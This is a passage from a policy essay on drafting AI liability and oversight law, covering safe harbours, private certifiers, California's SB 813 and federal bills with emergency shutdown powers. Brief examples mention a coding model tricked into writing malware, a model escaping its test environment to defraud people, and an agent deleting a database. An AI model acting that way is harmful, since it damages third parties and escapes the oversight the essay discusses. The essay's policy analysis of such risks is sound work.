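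A minimum share of fault can deal with the extreme cases. A clause might read: "Companies liable for the same harm are jointly and severally liable to the claimant, after any reduction for the claimant's own fault. A company less than 20% at fault is liable only for its own share, unless the harm is death or personal injury." The developer with 5% of the fault would be liable for $500,000 if the loss were purely financial, but for the full $9 million if the victim had been badly injured. The 20% figure is arbitrary, and companies just above it would fight hard over a percentage point or two.

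The statute should also let the court assign a share to any company that contributed to the harm, even one that is neither a developer nor a deployer. Otherwise the court might divide Railway's share among the other three, or leave the victim to bring a second lawsuit under different law.

### Contracts that move the cost

A developer can undo a division of liability with a contract that requires the deployer to repay any damages the developer pays. Suppose the deployer in the $10 million case is solvent and has signed such a contract. The victim still recovers $9 million, but the deployer, which was 30% at fault, ends up paying all of it. The developer, which was 60% at fault, pays nothing and has less reason to make its next model safer.

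Section 201 of the AI LEAD Act prohibits a developer's contract with a deployer from waiving rights, ruling out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limiting liability for harm from the system. The same prohibition applies to the terms that developers and deployers set for users. Prohibited terms are unenforceable, and including them is itself a ground for a lawsuit. H.792 has no equivalent provision.

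However, the section may not cover the repayment promise. The promise leaves the developer fully liable to the victim and only determines who bears the cost afterwards, so a developer would argue that it does not "limit" the developer's liability. A drafter could close the gap by extending the section to cover terms that require a deployer to repay a developer for the developer's own share of the fault.

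Large companies have a reasonable case for keeping some freedom to bargain over liability. A bank may know better than a developer how it will use a model, and may accept more of the risk in return for a lower price. A village clinic that clicks "I agree" hasn't negotiated its terms. A statute could let large deployers take on a developer's share of liability through a separately negotiated agreement, but make the same term void against small businesses and consumers. No agreement between a developer and a deployer should reduce what a victim can recover.

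The word "unreasonably" allows for this distinction, but it will also lead to lawsuits over ordinary caps on damages. A drafter could name the clearest cases, such as a term that caps a developer's liability for a death at the price of a month's subscription. An American state would find it harder to copy the rule on courts and procedures, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state laws that single out agreements to arbitrate disputes.

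## Deciding what compliance with the code does to liability

A developer can follow the safety code and still cause harm. If the victim sues, the developer will argue that its compliance proves it took enough care, and the statute should tell the court how to treat that argument. A drafter has four main options:

- *Evidence*: the court weighs compliance along with everything else and may still find the developer careless.
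- *Presumption of care*: the court assumes that a compliant developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise.
- *Immunity*, also called a safe harbour: a compliant developer owes nothing, even if it was careless in a way the code did not cover.
- *Proof of fault*: a developer that broke the code was negligent and cannot argue that it acted reasonably anyway.

Proof of fault deals only with breach, so a statute can combine it with any of the other three.

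In a hypothetical case, a criminal tricks a coding model into writing malware that shuts down the refrigeration at a food warehouse. Stock worth $2 million spoils, and the warehouse sues the model's developer for negligence. The safety code requires developers to run a set of tests for such tricks and fix any weakness they find. In one version, the developer passed every test, but three weeks before the attack it ignored a researcher's warning about a new trick that the tests did not cover. In the other, the developer skipped a test that would have caught the trick.

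| Legal effect | Code followed, warning ignored | Code broken, test skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The warehouse has a good chance, because the warning counts against the developer | The warehouse probably wins, though the developer can argue that skipping the test was reasonable |
| Presumption of care | The warehouse wins only if the warning outweighs the presumption | No presumption, so the same as above |
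| Immunity | The warehouse loses | No immunity, so the same as above |
| Proof of fault | No breach, so ordinary negligence rules apply | The warehouse has to prove only that the skipped test caused its loss |

Many American courts treat breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself, but compliance as only evidence of reasonable care. They may treat an AI safety code the same way if it doesn't specify the effect of breach and compliance. In Britain, courts must take Ofcom's codes into account. A victim who proves fault must still prove that it caused the harm. For example, if a developer skipped only a test for whether its model helps with biological weapons, a warehouse suing over unrelated damage would gain nothing from that breach.

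How much a presumption matters depends on the evidence needed to rebut it. The warehouse already has to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence case, so a presumption that any contrary evidence can rebut changes little, but one that takes "clear and convincing" evidence to rebut could decide the case.

A strong presumption can also weaken incentives. In the earlier example, the developer would buy the $2 million monitoring system only if a court had more than a 40% chance of noticing its absence. If the code did not require the system and a presumption cut that chance from 60% to 30%, the developer would not buy it.

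Care is not a defence under strict liability, so treating compliance as evidence or a presumption of care makes no difference. But giving immunity to every compliant developer would largely cancel a rule of strict liability for catastrophes.

### The case against standards written by courts

In 2025, Ball proposed a form of immunity, starting from the argument that courts should not write the safety standards for frontier AI. Judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first standards in whatever cases happened to reach them. Most injury lawsuits end in settlement or dismissal, so they would leave few precedents to guide developers. Ball fears that a single bad ruling could set American developers back by months while they compete with China.

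Ball also objects to making developers pay for their users' misuse. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. An electricity company may be liable for a fire caused by a badly maintained line, but not for what its customers do with the power. Ball expects AI to become just as basic to the economy and thinks its developers should have similar protection.

Negligence normally covers only foreseeable harm, but this limit may not help developers much, because people can use intelligence for almost anything. Ball imagines a world of apes in which somebody finds a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence, and asks whether a finder who sells the water should be liable for everything the drinkers ever do.

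Lawyers also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Anthropic would be by far the easiest of the three companies for an American victim to sue, even if it played only a small part in the harm.

The point about expertise is a good one. In the warehouse case, a jury would have to decide how quickly a careful developer responds to a researcher's warning, with no professional standard to go by. The comparison with telephones is less convincing, because a developer decides which requests its model refuses, while a phone company cannot make its lines reject fraudulent calls. Ball also acknowledges that many of these protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in America, whereas joining the proposed scheme would be voluntary. The comparison therefore supports immunity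 under a compulsory code better than under an optional one.

### Private certification in exchange for protection

Ball's scheme would work as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission to license private certifiers that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. A developer may choose to join one of them. The certifier publishes standards for safety and security and audits the developer once a year.
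3. A certified developer is immune from tort claims over harm that results from other people's misuse of its models.
4. The developer loses this protection for conduct that is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The certifier can withdraw protection from a developer that breaks its standards, and the commission can revoke the licence of a certifier that ignores such breaches.

The commission would include officials with AI expertise and members appointed by Congress and the president. It would review each certifier's licence periodically but would have no broad rulemaking power, because Ball wants to keep it from expanding its role. Certifiers could specialise, for instance in models with downloadable weights.

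The immunity has limits. If a model escaped from its developer's own test environment and defrauded strangers, the developer would still be liable. The immunity also would not block claims under consumer protection and civil rights statutes. The warehouse, however, would be suing over a user's misuse, so it could win only by showing that ignoring the warning for three weeks was grossly negligent or reckless. Many lawsuits would probably depend on that question, which a jury would still have to answer.

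Ball would discourage developers from choosing the most lenient certifier by having all of a certifier's clients lose their protection if its licence is revoked. Suppose companies A and B both join a lax certifier, and B's model then causes a major harm. If the commission revokes the certifier's licence, A loses its protection too. A careful company therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier that accepts careless ones.

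Ball also offers milder versions. The immunity could apply only to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million. Above that level, developers could get either a presumption of care or no protection. Alternatively, a presumption of care could replace the immunity for every claim, although some developers might then not join.

### Regulatory markets

Ball took much of this idea from Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which argues that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry bodies with that skill have no democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. Under its proposal, the government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators to achieve it. A private regulator of banks might build software that automatically samples each bank's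 transactions and checks how its AI systems perform.

Under this model companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, though they can choose which one. The government has no need to attract them with immunity, so a drafter who likes the idea of private certifiers can adopt it without changing liability at all. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.)

### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

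California first considered a much broader liability shield than Ball's. In March 2025, State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 proposed letting the attorney general designate private certifiers. A defendant could have defeated a claim for injury or property damage by showing that the AI system was certified when the harm occurred, unless the misconduct was intentional.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), noted that this would protect deployers as well as developers. A company could notice serious faults in certified driving software, put its cars on the road anyway and owe nothing to the family of a pedestrian killed by one of them. Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier, and Ball was a fellow there. Consumer lawyers opposed the shield, while the state's Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened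 care" were undefined.

McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a presumption of care for developers only. A victim could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contradicted it, so it might have changed few results. A later version of the bill dropped the presumption too. In July 2026, amendments set out in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) added a clause that treats an audit as evidence.

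Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to hire one. California considered immunity and a presumption before deciding to treat audits as evidence. In a lawsuit, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability.

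The clause has a small drafting problem because it makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" relevant, whatever the auditor found. A developer that failed an audit could try to present the audit as a sign of care. A drafter who copies the clause should refer to the audit's results.

### Protection in exchange for disclosure

Some bills would protect developers that publish information, even if no one has certified that their models are safe. Illinois's SB 3444 would free frontier developers from liability for incidents that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer must have published a safety plan and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Gabriel Weil, who favours strict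 liability, told Munis that the bill offered "near total protection" in return for a very weak requirement.

The bill also protects developers in the wrong cases. In Ball's milder version, protection shrinks as the harm grows, but under SB 3444 it begins only when the harm is catastrophic. The family of one victim could therefore sue a careless developer, but the families of 100 victims could not. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) lists a February 2026 referral as the last action, and experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass.

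The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025 as the U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025), is more careful. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. It would protect a developer only when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product to serve a client and the product makes an error. To qualify, the developer must publish three things before release and keep them up to date:

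- a *model card*, which describes the training data, tests, intended uses and limits
- the *model specification*, with redactions only for trade secrets unrelated to safety
- clear guidance for professionals on the product's known failures and suitable uses.

The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. The developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. Suppose a developer learns on 1 June that its medical model confuses two doses of a drug. If the error harms a patient on 20 June, the developer is still immune unless its silence was reckless. If the developer has published nothing by 1 July and a doctor who would have acted on a warning harms a patient on 10 July, the immunity does not apply.

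This arrangement rewards developers for disclosing faults they might otherwise hide for fear of lawsuits. It also suits hospitals and law firms, where a trained person can act on the information and the patient or client can still sue that person. But the Act does not require the model to be safe. A developer could describe a dangerous fault accurately, leave it unrepaired and keep its immunity, provided its conduct was not reckless. A drafter could add a duty to repair serious faults within a reasonable time.

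### The Texas defence

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect on 1 January 2026. Under section 552.105, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the generative AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, or with another recognised framework. Lawyers sometimes describe the law as protecting companies that follow NIST's framework, but following it is not enough if someone else finds the violation first.

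However, the company does not need the framework if it discovers the violation through testing, state guidelines or feedback from any person "who believes a violation has occurred", so a complaint from a victim could be enough. The section also does not require the company to fix what it discovers. A drafter should require prompt repair and deny the defence to a company that waited for a complaint about a problem it already knew about.

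The defence also fits the law's prohibitions badly. Most of them concern intentional conduct, such as designing a system to encourage self-harm, and a company usually knows what it intended without an internal review. The defence might help a large company that discovers a rogue team, but it would make more sense in a law about carelessness.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Texas law, and the penalty for a violation that the company cannot cure is up to $200,000. The defence protects companies from actions under that section, so the warehouse could probably still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

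Data breach law adopted similar defences earlier. Ohio gives companies with appropriate security controls a defence to tort claims. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* warns that under Texas's later version, victims may argue that a company "conforms" to a security framework only by complying completely. The AI law's phrase "substantially complies" avoids that argument but leaves courts to decide which failures are too serious to overlook.

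### Certifiers that compete on leniency

The California Senate committee warned that certifiers competing for business would have a reason to lower their standards. Clark and Hadfield had already addressed this concern in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), their first version of the idea. They argued that private regulators would compete on matters such as cost but not on how well they protect the public, because each would have to achieve the government's required outcomes to keep its licence.

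This works for harms frequent enough to count, such as fraud, but not for rare disasters. If a certifier's clients together run a 1% risk of a catastrophe each year, the certifier has about a 97% chance of getting through a three-year licence without one. The government would have to inspect the certifier's tests, because the certifier's record would look perfect until the disaster happened.

Ball's threat to strip every client of protection may also be too weak. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $5 million a year, and losing protection would cost the developer $100 million. The developer would avoid that certifier only if it thought the yearly chance of revocation was above 5%. A commission might hesitate to revoke the licence of a certifier that covered half the industry, since careful companies would lose protection along with careless ones. Giving careful companies 90 days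 to switch certifiers would make revocation easier, but it would also reduce their incentive to avoid lax certifiers.

Under California's final law, a verifier may charge the market rate, but its pay cannot depend on the result. This addresses one cause of leniency, but a verifier may still be lenient in the hope that the client will hire it again. A regulator could remove that incentive by assigning a verifier to each developer and paying verifiers from a common fund. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models regulatory markets mathematically, also raises the question of whether AI companies would buy the start-ups that regulate them. A statute could prohibit such purchases.

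### A code that falls behind the risk

In the warehouse case, criminals find a trick before the code's drafters do. Supporters of private certification reply that certifiers can revise their standards much faster than a legislature can. They probably can, but immunity would still protect a developer that ignored a new danger between revisions.

The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general revoke a certifier's designation if a certified system caused significant harm or if new technology had made the certifier's methods obsolete. But the defence depended on whether the system was certified at the time of the injury, so the people whose injuries led to the revocation would still have had no claim.

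Protection should therefore end when the developer learns of a danger, before the next person is hurt. A clause might read: "This Act does not protect a developer from liability for harm from a danger that an incident report or credible warning had brought to its attention at least 14 days before the harm, unless the developer had taken reasonable steps against the danger." The warehouse could then sue, because the developer had ignored the warning for three weeks. If the regulator sent each incident report to every developer, an accident at one company would put the others on notice.

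This clause creates two problems. Developers receive many warnings, some of them wrong, and would dispute which were "credible". Because the clause depends on what developers know, it also gives them a reason not to look for dangers. Sending incident reports to every developer reduces the second problem but does not remove it, because some dangers will appear only in a developer's own tests.

### Victims who go uncompensated

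Immunity leaves the warehouse with the $2 million loss unless it can find the criminal or has insurance. Ball notes that the federal programme for vaccine injuries delivers an estimated 85% of its money to victims, compared with about half for lawsuits. But that programme compensates injured people as well as protecting manufacturers, while Ball's scheme has no fund for victims. A legislature that uses the vaccine programme as its model should also include compensation for victims.

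The effect of certification on accidents depends on the standard, although supporters may reply that certified developers will cause fewer accidents because they have to meet a higher one. In the earlier example based on Shavell's model, full immunity for meeting the low standard of 9 would lead the riskier developer to cut its care from 34 to 9, raising the social cost from 193 to 518. Raising the standard to 49 would lower the cost only to 198, the same as with no liability.

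The best default is to treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care and a breach as proof of fault. This gives developers a clear minimum standard and still gives them a reason to act on dangers the code has missed. If legislators want to reward certification further, they could exempt compliant developers from *punitive damages*, which courts add to compensation for the victim's loss in order to punish the defendant. The developer would have some certainty about its worst-case liability, and the warehouse could still recover its $2 million.

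## Building oversight that can be revised

Courts can sensibly treat compliance with a code as evidence of care only while the code describes good practice. In the warehouse case, criminals found a trick that the required tests did not cover. Under *adaptive oversight*, a regulator could add the trick to the tests without waiting for a new statute.

Governments often revise rules only when events force them to. CSIS says the European Union "scrambled" to change its draft AI Act when generative models appeared. In a 2010 survey of American health, safety and environmental rules, McCray, Oye and Petersen named the alternative *planned adaptation*, in which a regulator commits in advance to revisit a rule and to gather the evidence needed for that review. Bennear and Wiener's *Adaptive Regulation* (2019) distinguishes rules that adjust automatically by a formula from rules that an official must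 decide to change.

The US Clean Air Act is an old example of planned adaptation. It requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common pollutants every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. The agency has often been late. In 1994, after the American Lung Association sued, a federal court ordered it to finish an overdue review of its limits on airborne particles. Review deadlines are much more useful when someone outside the agency can enforce them.

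A drafter who wants planned adaptation has to settle five matters:

- who gathers the evidence
- what triggers a review
- what the regulator may change without a new statute
- how quickly a change takes effect
- who can challenge a change, or a failure to make one.

### Four American proposals

Four federal proposals from late 2026 settle these matters in very different ways. None was law in December 2026.

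Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Jacobs described it as "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act appeared the same week. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the first version of the older FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support.

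*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The fourth proposal, Anthropic's draft, would have a court decide whether to block a model.

| | Who tests the models | Federal safety standards | How the government stops a release | Stronger state laws |
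|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding | The Commerce Secretary blocks it | Remain |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Enforced through approval | The regulator withholds approval | Remain |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers | None binding | The government blocks it | Remain |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | None, and no power to set any | A federal court blocks it | Mostly overridden for frontier AI |

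Unlike the others, the MONITOR Act bars a developer from releasing its model until officials approve it, so the model stays unreleased if they do nothing. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer can release a model unless the government goes to court and wins.

### Who gathers the evidence

A regulator that depends on companies for its evidence will tend to revise its rules when it suits those companies. Incident reports help, but they arrive after something has gone wrong, while tests can find a danger earlier.

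The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. The evaluators could see a model while its developer can still change it. But they might also come to see risks as the companies do, or hope to work for the companies later. Bank supervisors also station staff inside large banks, and rotate them partly for this reason. An AI regulator could do the same.

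The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent verifiers, private bodies like those Ball proposed. Private firms can pay higher salaries than a government and may hire experts sooner. But a market of verifiers makes most sense when there are many companies to verify. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), commenting on a plan to build such a market from scratch, counts roughly five frontier laboratories. It suggests that government testing could be both faster and more independent at that scale.

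Someone also has to watch for trends that no single company's tests would show. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, track to what extent AI systems do the research that produces their successors.

The body that investigates failures should preferably not be the one that wrote the rules, because a bad rule may be the cause and the body would then have to criticise its own work. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to adopt them. None of the four proposals seems to include an equivalent for AI. A drafter could assign the investigations to a public AI safety institute and require the regulator to respond to the institute's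 recommendations within, say, 30 days.

### What triggers a review

#### Scheduled reviews

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the regulator to review its minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks at least once a year, and the thresholds that determine which companies the Act covers at least once every two years. After each review of the thresholds, the regulator would have to publish its conclusion and reasons, even if it changed nothing. This is useful because critics can respond to published reasons and a court can examine them.

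A schedule guarantees regular reviews but doesn't adjust to events. If the regulator completes its yearly review in January and an agent escapes from a test environment in February, the next required review could be 11 months away.

#### Reviews after an event

A statute can require a review when certain events occur, whatever the date. The July text does something similar for verifiers. The regulator must revoke a verifier's licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete, or if models it has verified turn out not to be safe enough. The verifier keeps the licence if it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. To get a licence, a verifier must explain how its methods will keep pace with changes in AI.

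The July text lets the regulator decide when it has learned enough to reopen its own rules. A stricter clause might read: "The Authority shall begin a review of the relevant tests within 14 days of receiving a report that a model caused or nearly caused serious harm in a way that the tests did not cover." If the regulator received hundreds of such reports, it could group them, but it could not postpone them all until January.

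#### Expiry dates

An expiry date, or *sunset clause*, ends a provision unless somebody renews it. Unlike a review, it forces a decision. Its effect depends on what expires. If the duty to test models expired after three years and Congress could not agree on a replacement, developers would no longer be required to test them.

Expiry dates are safest on provisions that restrict other protections. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed overriding certain state AI laws for only three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. If Congress then did nothing, the states would get their powers back. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft could have overridden three states' laws on frontier developers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework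 so far but judged that overriding so many state laws, even for three years, would make it do more harm than good.

### What the regulator can change without a new statute

The July text of the FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The regulator can raise that threshold by regulation but cannot lower it. The same section directs the regulator to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". These provisions can conflict. If a new training method produced the abilities of a 10^26 model with only 10^25 operations, the regulator would have to lower the threshold to cover the dangerous models, which the Act does not allow.

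The drafters may have wanted to reassure small companies that no official could bring them under the Act. A statute can give much of that reassurance by letting the regulator lower the threshold no further than a fixed limit, such as 10^25 operations, and only for models that fail a test for dangerous capabilities.

The SAFE AI Act would let the government set binding safety standards and revise them. CAISI could also require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them, and to maintain human oversight of the work at a level CAISI sets. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

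#### Limits on growth

CAISI could cap an input, such as the computing power a company uses for a training run. It could check compliance from the company's records, but a better training method would still let capabilities grow under the cap. Limiting capabilities directly avoids that problem but requires an agreed way to measure them. The company would have to test its model repeatedly during training and stop when the model reached the limit.

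Such measurements are still immature. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. This immaturity is a reason to put the power in the statute and leave the measure to regulations. If the statute fixed the measure, a company could concentrate its effort on abilities that an outdated measure missed.

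#### Drafts that give the regulator little to revise

Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, as Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Since the draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law overriding state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

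Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research better than those in the July FRONTIER Act. An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs said it would revise the language on state laws. The other provisions would still be hard to correct if they turned out to be wrong.

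The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards either, but it leaves stronger state laws in force. Its supporters expect verifiers to adapt the oversight. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, which also sponsored California's bill on private certifiers. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he argues that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work" and favors verifiers that compete and answer for real-world results. His argument is a good one against putting detailed rules in a statute, but it is weaker against letting a regulator set a minimum that it can revise, because competing verifiers could still improve on that minimum.

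In the United States, a drafter should expressly state each power to revise. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A company can argue that a regulator's power to "update" a threshold does not include lowering it, but that argument is much harder to make if the statute says "raise or lower."

### Trying out a rule before making it permanent

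A regulator that doubts whether a new rule will work can try it on a small scale. In a *regulatory sandbox*, a company tests a product under official supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. The EU AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. Under the Act, a company that follows the agreed plan in good faith avoids administrative fines but remains liable for damage to other people. A drafter should copy both provisions, because people harmed by a sandbox test need compensation as much as anyone else who is harmed.

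Sandboxes mostly test products, but a regulator can test a rule in much the same way. Take the earlier proposal that nurses should have enough time to review a chatbot's replies. A regulator could randomly assign 100 clinics to a limit of 30 replies an hour and let another 100 continue as before. It could then plant known errors in practice sessions and count how many the nurses in each group caught. If the limit made no difference, the regulator would have avoided imposing a useless rule on every clinic.

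This method works much better for deployers than for frontier developers. There are only about five frontier laboratories, so a difference between two groups of them could easily be due to the companies rather than the rule. The regulator could instead apply a new test to all frontier models for six months without penalties, publish the results and then decide whether to require a pass.

### How far AI moves while the law waits

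Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, provides a way to judge that delay in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which are largely about software, this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Over *t* months it therefore grows by a factor of

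2^(t / 3.6).

Five doublings fit into 18 months, so the formula gives a factor of 32. The table applies it to the delays in the bills, starting from the 27 hours that the best public models reach on METR's newer, harder tasks.

| Delay | Example | Doublings | Growth | Length of task by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | First rules under the July FRONTIER Act | 1.6 | 3 times | 84 hours, or 2 working weeks |
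| 1 year | Its review of safety frameworks | 3.3 | 10 times | 270 hours, or 7 working weeks |
| 18 months | Start of most SAFE AI Act measures | 5 | 32 times | 860 hours, or 22 working weeks |
| 2 years | FRONTIER's review of thresholds | 6.7 | 100 times | 2,700 hours, or 69 working weeks |

The delay is longer than the interval between reviews because the regulator also needs time to make the change. Under the July text, a new threshold cannot take effect until 180 days after the regulator publishes it. Two years plus 180 days gives a factor of more than 300, not counting the time for public comments.

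These figures assume that the trend continues. If the doubling time rose to seven months, there would still be about sixfold growth during the 18-month delay. An evaluator who wrote a test when the bill passed would probably have to replace it before the duty to use it took effect.

Task length is not itself a measure of risk, and a model that can do tasks 32 times as long is not 32 times as dangerous. Completing half of a set of software tasks is weak evidence of whether a model can help make a pathogen. Some harms don't require skill at long tasks. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds, and a chatbot can encourage self-harm in a short conversation. Harm also depends on the model's safeguards, who uses it and which systems it can reach. A company could greatly increase the harm an unchanged model can do by giving it access to millions of bank accounts.

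The calculation is better used as a guide to how quickly evidence goes out of date. Longer tasks matter because an agent that can work alone for weeks can attempt things that no short test would reveal, and people have fewer chances to notice a mistake. A regulator could call for new tests after a large rise in task length and use the results to decide whether to tighten the rules.

#### Shortening the delay

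Some delay is unavoidable because a government needs time to hire and train evaluators, but some duties need less preparation than others. Companies already write safety frameworks and could send them to a regulator within weeks. An amendment to H.R. 9363, published by the House Science Committee (2026), would give the Commerce Department 60 days to establish a federal AI centre. The White House's AI task force has moved faster, setting a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors.

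After 60 days, the statute could require companies to report incidents, give evaluators access, and follow their existing frameworks. It could allow 12 months for the first full set of government standards. If the regulator missed that deadline, a temporary standard written into the statute could apply until the full set was ready.

Congress can sometimes move quickly. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the July FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in only seven weeks. But introducing a bill is easier than passing one, and the act had not passed by December.

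### Emergency powers

Even a fast review takes weeks, so a regulator may need the power to stop a model at once. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how the July FRONTIER Act would grant this power. Suppose a verifier concludes on 1 March that a new model would help amateurs make a pathogen, and the developer plans to release it on 8 March.

1. The verifier has 72 hours, until 4 March, to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.
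2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary finding. The developer must first have notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too close to allow it.
3. A provisional order made on 5 March expires after 45 days, on 19 April.
4. The Secretary can replace it with a final order, supported by a written finding, that lasts 90 days. Renewing a final order requires a new finding.

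The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington. Each order also goes to Congress. The expiry dates are valuable because they make the government keep showing that the danger exists.

Anthropic's draft also gives evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk. But the Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court with its own detailed case before anyone could block the model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the Department or the evaluators. If no judge acted by 8 March, the developer could release the model, and if its weights were downloadable, a later order would be almost useless.

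There is a serious argument for going to court first, because an order to withdraw its main product could ruin a company, and a minister might use the power to punish a political opponent. Hashim notes that Anthropic itself has been the target of a "capricious executive branch". But a court can also protect a company after a short provisional order. The money a developer loses in a few weeks' delay matters less than the lives that could be lost if it releases a model that helps to make pathogens. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September under which the government could block a release and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court.

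Anthropic's draft would also require the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objects that the draft does not mention the harm from leaving the model available. A drafter can correct this by adding a clause that requires the court to weigh both harms.

#### Defining an emergency

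Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that an emergency law must settle what evidence triggers a shutdown, who can order it and whether anyone has tested the procedure. The July FRONTIER Act is clear about who can order a shutdown but weak on the evidence required. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. The Secretary could therefore call a risk imminent because a model presents it today, even if nobody expected the harm for ten years. A company would argue that "imminent" must require something more. The statute could instead require a reasonable belief that serious harm may occur before the regulator can complete an ordinary review.

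Two emergency powers can also conflict. A separate bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). But the July FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both, it would have to say which applied.

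The SAFE AI Act would make emergency orders available almost immediately, but most of its other measures would wait 18 months. During that time, the Secretary could stop a dangerous model but might lack the evaluators to discover that it was dangerous. This is another reason to give evaluators access early.

### The costs of revising quickly

#### Legal certainty

A developer may spend months and a lot of money training a model. If a new standard arrives in the last week, the developer may have to delay a model that met every rule when training began. The July text protects companies by waiting 180 days before a new threshold applies and applying it only to later obligations. By METR's trend, however, the length of tasks that AI models can complete roughly triples in that time.

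The notice period should depend on what the regulator changes. A company can run an extra test within two weeks, but one newly covered by the law needs longer to hire staff and write a framework. A clause might allow 14 days for a new test or report and 90 days for a change that brings in new companies. The regulator could shorten either period if it published evidence of an urgent danger.

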